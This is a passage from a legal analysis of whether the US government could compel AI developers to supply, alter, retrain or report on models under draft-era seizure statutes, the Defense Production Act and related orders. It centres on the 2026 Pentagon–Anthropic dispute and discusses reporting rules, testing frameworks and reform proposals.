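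Large orders also face a delay. If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees of both houses and then wait 60 days, not counting long recesses. The statute also lets either house block the order during that time. This one-house veto is almost certainly invalid after the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes, but the notice and waiting requirements probably still apply. The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts had ceilings well above $25 million, so an order on that scale would be subject to the wait and of little use to an official who wants a company to comply within days.

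The hardest condition to meet is that section 18 covers only "articles or materials". It does not mention services, though the current Defense Production Act does. When the Pentagon uses a hosted model, it sends questions to computers that the developer controls and gets answers back, but it receives no physical goods. A court would probably call this a service.

A copy of the weights is a closer case. The government could cite decisions that treat software as "goods" in commercial contracts, and the words "producing or furnishing" in section 18 itself. The developer has better precedent on the word "articles". In ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff statute means material things, which excluded digital models of teeth that a company had sent over the internet. In 2012, another appeals court held that source code a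 Goldman Sachs programmer had uploaded to a server was not "goods" under the federal stolen property law. Both courts were reading other statutes, and both cases involved electronic transfers, so the government might try to avoid these rulings by ordering the weights on a hard drive. It would be odd for the outcome to depend on the use of a physical drive, but ClearCorrect leaves room for that argument, and a judge worried about national security might accept it.

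If a court did accept this argument, section 18 would put the government in a surprisingly strong position in a dispute over safeguards. The President may order articles of a particular "kind or quality", and a company that makes a different kind must still comply if it can readily convert. The Pentagon could specify a model that does not refuse targeting requests, or one with stricter limits than the commercial version. Either way, the order would apply only to the copies it bought. Section 18 does not let the government decide what the developer sells to anyone else, or stop it from selling. Congress knew how to write a broader power, since a separate subsection lets the Secretary of Defense make every steel producer in the country set aside a share of its output for military suppliers, but it has never added a similar provision for software.

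Taking possession would also achieve less than it did in 1944. The President may seize a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order, but AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies that would not have refused an order. Even if the developer owns the building, the government would get the servers without any guarantee of keeping the staff, because section 18 does not oblige a company's employees to stay. The government might be able to keep a model running without them, but retraining it would take people who know how.

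### The wartime statute and the lapsed one

A second seizure law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly section 2538), covers more but applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the President order "necessary products or materials" from any person or industry that usually makes them or could make them. It has no $25 million threshold or waiting period, and Congress need not have authorized the purchase. Software fits more easily under "products" than under "articles", but this statute does not mention services either. The seizure power covers plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", which might include a data center that serves a military model.

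Section 4882 does not define war. In *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (July 2026), the anti-draft campaigner Edward Hasbrouck described the country as being in the middle of an unpopular war with Iran. Whether fighting without a declaration from Congress is a "time of war" depends on the statute. Military courts treated Korea as one when they punished a soldier more severely for sleeping on guard duty, but in 1970 they refused to treat Vietnam as one when the Army wanted to court-martial a civilian. A judge could follow either precedent. The words "or when war is imminent" help the government because they show that Congress did not want the President to wait for a formal declaration.

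The Defense Production Act once authorized seizure too. Title II, enacted in 1950, let the President requisition equipment, supplies and materials needed for national defense if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them. Congress let the title lapse in 1953. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the Act through Titles I, III and VII, which cover priority orders and allocation, production incentives, and general provisions. An official who threatens to "seize" a model under the Act today is relying on a lapsed power, although the threat may refer to a compulsory order.

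### If lives, why not code?

Black's remark in the Bethlehem Steel case, that the power to draft businesses "can be no less", is the argument from conscription in a sentence. Applied to a frontier developer, it has five steps:

1. The government may compel a citizen to serve in the armed forces and risk death.
2. Being forced to risk death is a heavier burden than being forced to give up property or change a product.
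3. A government that may impose the heavier burden may impose the lighter one.
4. The government may therefore compel a company to supply, alter or surrender an AI model.
5. So the President may order a developer to do it.

The first step is sound if "the government" means Congress. In 1917, 1940 and 1948 the President could not draft anyone until Congress authorized it, and Presidents have lacked that authority since 1973. The second step is hard to dispute morally, but the Constitution does not rank burdens this way, since it guarantees payment to the owner of a requisitioned truck but not to the soldier drafted to drive it.

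The argument fails at its third step. Constitutional powers have particular subjects and limits, and a power to impose a severe burden for one purpose does not include every milder burden for other purposes. Congress may not make people go to church even though it may send them to war. The Third Amendment is an even closer example. In peacetime the government cannot house a soldier in someone's home without the owner's consent, and in wartime it can do so only "in a manner to be prescribed by law". These limits apply even though the government could draft the owner. Jackson used this amendment in the steel case to show that military need does not excuse a President from getting authorization from Congress.

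The fourth step is largely right about Congress, but it does not depend on the third. Lichter and Bethlehem Steel support it directly when the goods are for the armed forces. They offer less support for rules on what a company may release to the public, because the draft and the seizure laws were meant to raise and supply the armed forces, and a mandatory safety test for a consumer chatbot does neither. Congress could require such a test under its power over interstate commerce and would not need to invoke the draft.

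The precedents do not support the fifth step. Every compulsory service law, and nearly every seizure that the courts let stand, rested on an act of Congress, and most also rested on a war. North American Aviation is the best counterexample, but even there Congress had approved something close to what Roosevelt did. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that restrictions on open weights or access to models need an "explicit and unambiguous" grant from Congress. That standard may be too strict where an older statute plainly covers the order, as section 4882 might in a war. But the argument from conscription cannot replace a statute, and the government does not need it when Congress has already authorized the order.

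### Could the government draft AI engineers?

A seized data center would need staff, but an order to a company does not stop its employees from resigning. A government that wanted an unwilling developer's skills might therefore consider drafting the engineers.

The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, but courts have always allowed some compulsory public duties. The leading case, Butler v. Perry (1916), concerned a Florida law that required able-bodied men to work on county roads for six days a year, find a substitute, or pay three dollars. Jake Butler did none of these and went to jail. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. It reasoned that states had required road work since long before the amendment, and that the amendment did not end the duties people owe to the state, such as army and jury service.

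Butler concerned only six days of road work, so it is a weak precedent for compelling years of machine learning research. That work was also public, while a law that forced engineers to stay at a private AI company would look more like the labor laws the Court has struck down. In Pollock v. Williams (1944), the Court invalidated another Florida law, which punished workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. Justice Jackson wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment was meant to maintain "completely free and voluntary labor", although he accepted that society may compel some work, such as highway work.

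Congress came close to testing these limits in the Second World War. In January 1944 Roosevelt asked for a national service law that would let the government assign adults to essential civilian jobs. The bill, sponsored by Senator Warren Austin and Representative James Wadsworth, never got out of committee. He asked again a year later, and the House passed a bill covering men aged 18 to 45. The Senate rejected the final compromise in April 1945, about a month before Germany surrendered. Unions and business groups both opposed the idea. Even with twelve million Americans in uniform, Congress would not draft civilians into factories, so the courts never had to decide whether it had the power to do so.

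Drafting engineers into the military would be much easier to defend. Congress has drafted people by profession before. In 1950, during the Korean War, it passed a special draft for doctors and dentists. When one doctor sued, the government conceded that it had to give him medical work. The Army has also used soldiers for industrial labor. In the First World War, it sent more than 25,000 to the Pacific Northwest to cut spruce for aircraft, and many worked alongside civilian loggers in private camps.

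A plan for this kind of draft already exists for health workers. The U.S. Code's *Selective Service System* requires the agency to maintain a standby structure for registering and classifying people in health care occupations that the armed forces need. The plan covers men and women in dozens of fields, but the agency would need a new law to carry it out. There is no equivalent for AI, although the Act's opening declarations call for the "fullest possible utilization" of the country's technological and scientific manpower.

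According to Hasbrouck, the agency's exercises in January 2026 gave priority to a "special-skills" draft of men and women up to the age of 45, covering skills that might range from welding to computer networks, robotics and cyber security. Hasbrouck went to prison in the 1980s for organizing resistance to registration and is not a neutral source, but the idea is a natural extension of the health care plan. His list does not include machine learning researchers, but they could easily be added, and many are too old for the ordinary registration rolls, which stop at 26.

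Congress could probably enact a draft of engineers that courts would uphold, at least during a war. A drafted engineer would be a soldier, and the Army could lawfully order them to remove the safeguards from a model it already had, or to build better safeguards. But the draft would not give the government the model weights held by the engineer's former employer. The government would still need the company's consent or a statute that covers the weights.

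## Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act allows compulsory orders for services as well as goods, and for civilian programs as well as military ones. The 1948 draft law allows them only for goods for the armed forces, and imposes a 60-day wait on large orders that Title I does not. The President can use Title I without a declared emergency, after judging that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This makes Title I the main standing power for compelling an AI developer, and it is very likely what Defense Secretary Hegseth had in mind when he threatened Anthropic in February 2026.

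Congress passed the Act in September 1950, three months before Truman declared the Korean War emergency. Officials used it before that declaration. In October, they banned the construction of new bowling alleys and other places of amusement to save building materials for defense.

### What counts as national defense

The 1950 definition of "national defense" covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies with a substantial part in defense, and military aid to allies. Congress added the space program in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. It also changed "atomic energy" to "energy". The current definition, in 50 U.S.C. 4552, covers programs for all of these, plus stockpiling and "any directly related activity".

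Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. The Pentagon's use of Claude therefore qualifies easily, as does a program to keep AI-assisted hackers out of the power grid, but a program to stop chatbots from giving teenagers bad dieting advice almost certainly does not.

The government also needs an actual program rather than just a concern. Under a 2012 executive order that delegates the President's powers, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must first determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The determination does not require a proclamation or approval from a court or congressional committee.

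### What the President may order

Under the main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511, the President may require a company to perform defense contracts ahead of its other work. Orders with this priority are called rated orders. The Commerce Department's regulations create two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order, which the government reserves for its most urgent programs, goes ahead of both. The company must pass the rating on to its suppliers. An AI developer with a rated order would therefore place a rated order with the cloud company whose chips it rents, and that company would have to put the developer's defense work first.

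The government routinely issues priority orders under the Act. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that it used the Act about 300,000 times a year, mostly to keep ordinary military purchases on schedule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government already uses priority orders for software and IT services.

To secure that priority, the President may also "require acceptance and performance" of an order by anyone he finds capable of filling it, so that a company cannot avoid a rated order by turning it down. The statute leaves unclear whether a company is "capable" if it could make a product but never has. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to make a developer's engineers stay in their jobs.

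The last power in subsection (a), allocation, lets the President decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, if he thinks national defense calls for it. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court who wrote the CSET report on the Act, describes the provision's wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War, the government used the power to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian producers. It has hardly used the power since, except during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) stopped companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval.

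Subsection (b) bars the President from using any of these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Subsection (c) gives the President a separate power to direct supplies toward energy production, which requires its own findings.

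### Refusing an order

Commerce's regulations, at 15 C.F.R. 700.13, let a company refuse a rated order on several grounds. Three could matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any in the past two years.

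The last of these could protect a model that a developer runs internally and has never released. But all three apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so a company can rely on them against the Pentagon only if the Commerce Secretary does not intervene. The Secretary could not go beyond the statute, though, so if Congress did not authorize orders for products a company has never made, he could not require the company to accept them.

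A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, a company is not liable for damages or penalties that result from following an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic delayed a bank's work to fill a rated order from the Pentagon, the bank could not collect damages for the delay. The section also forbids companies from charging higher prices or imposing different terms for rated orders than for comparable ones.

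The Supreme Court held in Hercules, Inc. v. United States (1996) that this defense against lawsuits is not a promise to reimburse a company that loses or settles. The case concerned Agent Orange, a herbicide the government had ordered for the Vietnam War, partly through directives under the Act, and whose contents it had specified. Veterans sued the manufacturers over their illnesses, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of them then asked the government to reimburse their costs, which the Court refused to require. A developer that removed safeguards under orders could face the same problem. It might have a good defense if someone misused the model, but it would have no guarantee that the government would pay the costs of defending itself.

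### Three demands on Anthropic

The Pentagon had originally agreed to the two disputed limits in its contract with Anthropic. In January 2026, a memorandum from Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. He made his threat to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. His deadline passed without an order, so no official had to specify what the company would be required to do. An order could have required any of three things, and the government's legal position gets weaker with each one.

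The easiest order to defend under the Act is one for faster access to the same model. If Claude had been short of capacity and the Pentagon had wanted priority over other customers, an ordinary rated order would have been enough, because Anthropic sold that service and the Pentagon was already a customer. Nobody in the dispute seriously questioned this power, but using it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted.

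He probably wanted the same model without the contractual limits. Rozenshtein thinks that whether the government could compel this depends on how a court describes the demand. The government would call it the same product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities would not change. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. If a court accepted Anthropic's description, the government would need the authority to order products that a company does not make.

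According to Baker, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe the Act lets them force companies to accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply. The Trump administration acted on a similar view in March 2020, when it used the Act to require General Motors, which had never sold a ventilator, to accept a contract for them. But GM was already preparing to build ventilators with another company and did not sue, so the episode is not evidence that a court would agree. Baker thinks that if Congress wanted the Act to cover such orders, it should have said so clearly.

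Even if the government's description is accepted, Anthropic could invoke the regulation on regular terms of sale to refuse the order. Its usage policy applied to customers generally, but it had relaxed parts of the policy for some government agencies, so the Pentagon could argue that the terms were negotiable. Commerce could overrule the refusal. The government could also use its allocation power and argue that its authority to set "conditions" lets it require Anthropic to drop its limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

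Under the rules as they stood in February, Anthropic seems to have had a slightly better argument than the government. The Commerce Department's regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or where relying on them would severely disrupt the normal economy. The Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the contract. The rule against imposing different terms on rated orders also implies that the government gets the same terms as a comparable buyer, and no comparable buyer had the right to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. However, Commerce could rewrite its regulations, and a court might defer to the military on how urgent the need was.

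The most aggressive demand would have been to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, so Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is weaker here. The government still has a textual argument, because the Act defines services to include the "development" of a "critical technology item", and the President can designate a technology as critical. The government could add that Anthropic was able to retrain a model for it and had already done so commercially, by training versions of Claude for national security agencies that refused less often when handling classified material.

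But Anthropic chose to build those versions, and the Act's definitions describe what the President may order without settling whether he may order something new. Courts would also ask whether Congress clearly gave the President power to decide how a company trains its models. In the tariff case, all six justices in the majority refused to stretch a general word to cover a power that Congress had not mentioned. (Forced retraining would raise a separate objection about compelled speech.)

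### The iPhone cases

Courts have come closest to the retraining question in the FBI's attempts to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple objected, but the government dropped the case in March after someone else opened the phone, so no court ruled on the objections.

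Two weeks after the California order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request in a drug case. He concluded that the government was asking him for a power that Congress had decided not to grant.

Rozenshtein thinks the cases show that judges may be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product, although the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. The second point seems more important, because Orenstein's main objection was that Congress had not authorized the order, whereas Title I expressly authorizes some compulsion. He also applied a 1977 Supreme Court test that weighs the burden on the company, and Title I contains no such test. Nor was he ruling on an order to write new software, since the Brooklyn phone ran an older operating system that Apple could already bypass. The California case did involve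 such an order, but it ended too early to help either side.

Bullock expected that if the Pentagon had issued an order, Anthropic would have complied under protest and asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might have obtained within days. Complying first makes sense for an order about contract terms, because a court can restore them. It is riskier for an order to deliver a retrained model, because Anthropic could not easily get the model back once the Pentagon had copied it onto a classified network. Anthropic would therefore need the restraining order before delivery.

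Hegseth may not have needed to win in court because, as Baker observes, the availability of a power can be enough to get results through "consultation". By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. At the same time, Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel Anthropic to supply it.

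### Ordering stronger safeguards

A government that wanted more safeguards could rely on the same words. If the Pentagon bought a model under a rated order, it could ask for stricter refusals as easily as for looser ones, and Anthropic could raise the same objection that it does not sell such a product. Either way, the order would affect only what the government bought. However, under 50 U.S.C. 4514, nobody can use Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the President, or an official he designates who cannot delegate the decision, authorizes it. An order to remove a model's refusals on biological weapons for a military program might well need that approval, but an order to strengthen them would not.

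To protect the public, the government would have to change the version that everyone else uses, which would require the Act's allocation power. Read literally, the Act lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. A hosted model is a service, and national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. On this reading, he could allocate a model to the civilian market on condition that the developer first makes it refuse to help with attacks on the power grid. He would not need an emergency or a new statute to do so.

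The word "allocate" is an obstacle because it ordinarily means dividing up a supply. A condition such as "use this copper only for wiring" helps to divide the copper. A condition that changes how a product behaves for every customer is closer to product regulation, whereas Congress's aim in 1950 was military production. The limit on controlling the civilian market would probably also apply if a model counts as a "material", which the Act defines to include products and some related services. The President would then have to find that the model is scarce, but a developer can copy its weights as often as it likes, although the chips that run them are in short supply. The President would also have to show that the military needs the model and cannot get enough of it, even though the actual concern is that the public has too much access to it.

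A lawyer who argues that "conditions" lets the Pentagon use allocation to delete Anthropic's contract terms will struggle to explain why the same word would not let a later administration add terms for every customer. Likewise, if an advocate of mandatory safeguards wins a broad reading of the word, the next Defense Secretary could use that reading to delete contract terms.

### Withholding computing power

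The government would have a better case for allocating computing power than for allocating models. Chips are materials, data centers are facilities and rented computing is a service, and all can be scarce. Commerce's regulations let an allocation order require a company to switch a facility from one use to another. On a literal reading, officials could direct cloud companies to give their capacity to defense work and to developers whose models had passed safety tests, leaving none for a training run the officials considered dangerous.

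The 1950 ban on bowling alleys is a useful precedent because the government denied resources to a lawful activity to keep them for defense. But officials imposed it to save steel, not because they thought bowling was dangerous. An order that takes computing capacity because a defense laboratory needs it looks conventional, even if it delays a private training run as a side effect. If the government's aim is to stop the run, the defense need is a pretext, and the developer will look for evidence of that in emails.

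A genuine defense need would make the order much harder to challenge, but also less useful for safety. The government would have to pay for capacity it might not want, and the developer could rent chips elsewhere or wait. If the developer owned its data center, an order to leave it idle would not allocate its capacity to anyone, so the developer would have a strong argument that the order was really a ban on training. Title I is therefore better suited to delaying a training run than to preventing one.

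### Expiry and reform

Title I is a standing power, but it expires unless Congress renews it. The Act has had an expiry clause from the beginning, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which is why the first President Bush turned to section 18 of the military draft law just before the Gulf War. It lapsed again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, 2026, so it was in force when Hegseth made his threat.

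A stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extends the Act from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). If Congress does not extend the Act again, most of it will expire, including the power to issue new orders under Title I. The liability shield would survive because it is one of four sections outside the expiry clause, and section 18 would also survive.

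Trump has invoked the Act twice since June, neither time to compel a company, so neither use is a precedent for ordering an AI company to do anything. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June he authorized voluntary agreements with weapons manufacturers. On October 22 he used Title III, which funds production, to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

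The main proposal for reform is H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which a U.S. House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and delete the words "or appropriate" from subsection (a), so that the President would have to judge an order necessary. This deletion would help a developer whose model the Pentagon could easily replace with a competitor's.

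The bill would also require the President to be addressing a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this as a condition on every use of Title I, but the bill puts it in subsection (b), which deals only with controlling the civilian market. As the bill is worded, the Pentagon could still send Anthropic a rated order without any emergency, though the government would probably need one to put conditions on public access to a model.

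Even the broader reading might not change much, because the bill does not require a new emergency. An order about AI-assisted hacking from abroad could rely on the cyber emergency declared in 2015. A new time limit might matter more. The President could control a material in the civilian market for only a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days, and so could not turn Title I into a permanent licensing system for AI.

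The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and let agencies waive regulations, possibly including the rules that let a company refuse an order, to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. Lawsuits over the Act would be allowed only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bullock expected Anthropic to ask a local district judge for a restraining order. Under the bill, a developer would have to go to the appeals court instead, and would need it to act just as quickly.

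The House attached a reauthorization through 2031 to its annual defense bill, which it passed in July by four votes, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran and the growth in military spending. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate a final bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

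## Compelled reporting and testing before release

The Defense Production Act also lets the government require companies to provide information. This power is more modest than the powers to place orders or allocate supplies, but the Biden administration used it in the only federal attempt so far to make frontier developers report on their models.

### Section 705

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the President obtain information from any person, require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their "premises or property" and take sworn testimony. He can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a questionnaire can be as binding as a subpoena. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties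 as refusing a rated order.

The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Before officials use the power, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

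If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it tells them unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule commits a crime. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department could share a developer's answers with the Pentagon. Until 1992, the same section of the law expressly barred sharing old price-control records with most other agencies. The general confidentiality rule has no such wording, which suggests that it mainly protects companies against disclosure outside the government.

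Section 705 is due to lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends the Act. But it grants the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so the government could claim that it keeps the power until December 2028. A developer would answer that the section cannot extend the power once the section itself has lapsed. The government's reading seems better, because otherwise the two-year provision would have no effect.

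### Reporting a test and running one

Section 705 plainly allows the government to ask a developer for the results of dangerous-ability tests it has already run, if those results bear on national defense. Requiring the developer to run a new test is harder to justify. The government could point out that industry surveys already make companies work out figures they did not have. However, companies can answer a survey from what they know or can calculate from their records, while a test order makes them carry out an experiment. Section 705 also does not mention testing, and Congress tends to be explicit when it wants companies to generate test data. For example, the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency require factory owners to sample their emissions, and the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the agency order manufacturers to test chemicals.

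The government has a somewhat better argument for giving its own testers access to a model, because section 705 mentions inspecting property. If that lets an inspector watch a factory machine run, it may also let him test a model by prompting it. In Dow Chemical Co. v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's inspection power covered photographing a plant from the air, although Congress had not mentioned aerial photography. It reasoned that an agency's authority generally includes the usual and useful ways of investigating.

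A court might accept a short, supervised session on that basis. A month of attacks on the model with the government's own tools looks more like using property than inspecting it, and sending the weights to a government laboratory looks even less like inspection. The weights are something the company made, not documentation of what it did, which weakens any argument that officials can demand a copy of them as a "record."

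Section 705 also does not let the government delay a release. A developer could answer every question truthfully and release the model the same day. To delay the release, officials would need another power, such as export controls.

Officials could use the section to gather information before strengthening or removing safeguards, but it would not let them order either change. An official who wanted stricter refusals could ask where the existing ones fail, while someone who wanted to remove them could ask for records of how the developer trained the model to refuse.

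### Biden's reporting requirement

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to use the Act to demand reports on large models and large computing clusters. It set temporary thresholds, which Commerce could revise:

- A model was covered if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.
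- A cluster was covered if its machines sat in one data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to train a model at the general model threshold. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. The threshold for biology was lower because of a worry that a fairly small model trained on genetic data could help someone design a pathogen.

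Developers had to report the results of red-teaming, along with their training plans and the ownership of their model weights. Until the government issued testing guidance, this meant results on dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. But the order did not clearly require anyone to run these tests. This could discourage testing, because a company that tested less would have less to report.

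Commerce sent its first survey to developers in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter of any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer Commerce's questions. The proposal raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, and Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

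Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The revocation removed the instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705, so a later President could order the same reports again without going to Congress.

### Whether the requirement exceeded the Act

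Republican officials and technology trade groups objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defense, and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial industry that had no shortages. The Act's wording gives this objection some support. A study of industry's capacity to support defense would ordinarily cover what companies can produce and where their supply chains are weak, not whether a chatbot will explain to a member of the public how to culture a virus. The proposed rule also had no end date, so it resembled permanent supervision more than a study.

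Commerce's defenders could reply that it has used surveys of this kind for decades. They have covered industries from shipbuilding to semiconductors and required companies to answer in detail. Congress endorsed these surveys in 2003. In January 2024, the month of the first AI survey, Commerce began a mandatory survey of how American companies obtain older computer chips. Commerce argued that the military would depend on frontier models and so needed to know whether they were reliable and secure against foreign theft.

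No court ruled on the dispute. The reply seems right about most of what Commerce asked for. Computing clusters are industrial capacity in the ordinary sense, and a foreign military that obtained stolen weights could use the model an American company had built. Results from hacking tests also bear on national defense, because a model that can break into networks is a military asset as well as a danger. Results from biological tests are the hardest to defend as part of a study of industry, although the Act's definition of national defense includes emergency preparedness and homeland security. A court that rejected the biological questions could strike them and leave the rest of the survey in place.

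### Reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a separate power under section 6(b) of its founding statute to order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and practices. The FTC does not need to suspect a violation or show any connection with defense, and the power does not expire. In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports, and Justice Jackson wrote that an agency could make such a demand even out of "official curiosity".

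The Commission has already used section 6(b) on AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that run companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children before and after release. The 2025 orders come close to what Biden's order required, and they have a stronger statutory basis.

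The questions still have to relate to the FTC's work. The FTC could ask a developer what tests support a public claim that its model is safe, but a survey of which models could help a foreign army would be hard to connect to consumer protection or competition. Section 6(b) also covers only written reports, so it doesn't give FTC staff access to the model. If the FTC suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can demand documents too, as it did from OpenAI in July 2023. It cannot make a developer wait for approval before a release.

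### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Biden's order required developers to report on their tests. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the government seeks access to the models themselves, but developers may refuse.

The arrangement covers only cyber capabilities. Under the text in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to routine updates, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A model with ordinary hacking ability that could expertly guide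 someone in making pathogens would therefore fall outside it. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot reliably tell whether its model qualifies without asking.

The government gets access first, for up to 30 days. The trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, get access next, so public release may come later still. A draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Sacks welcomed the cut because developers could run the government's tests alongside their own and release on schedule.

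The order's denial of licensing power only stops officials from citing its section on frontier models as authority for a license. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce used one of them against Fable 5 later the same month.

Developers also give up some legal protection by cooperating voluntarily. The order calls for confidentiality, limits on use and protection of intellectual property, but it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A developer that answered a section 705 survey would be protected by that section's criminal penalty for leaks. One that voluntarily gave the government access to its model would have to rely on their agreement and on general laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. Limits on use matter particularly with the NSA, which breaks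 into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and without such limits could start using a model in its operations after getting access to test it.

The public does not know whether the agencies wrote such limits into the framework. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, but they do not obviously apply to the terms on which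 companies take part.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump told agencies to use for AI that day. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

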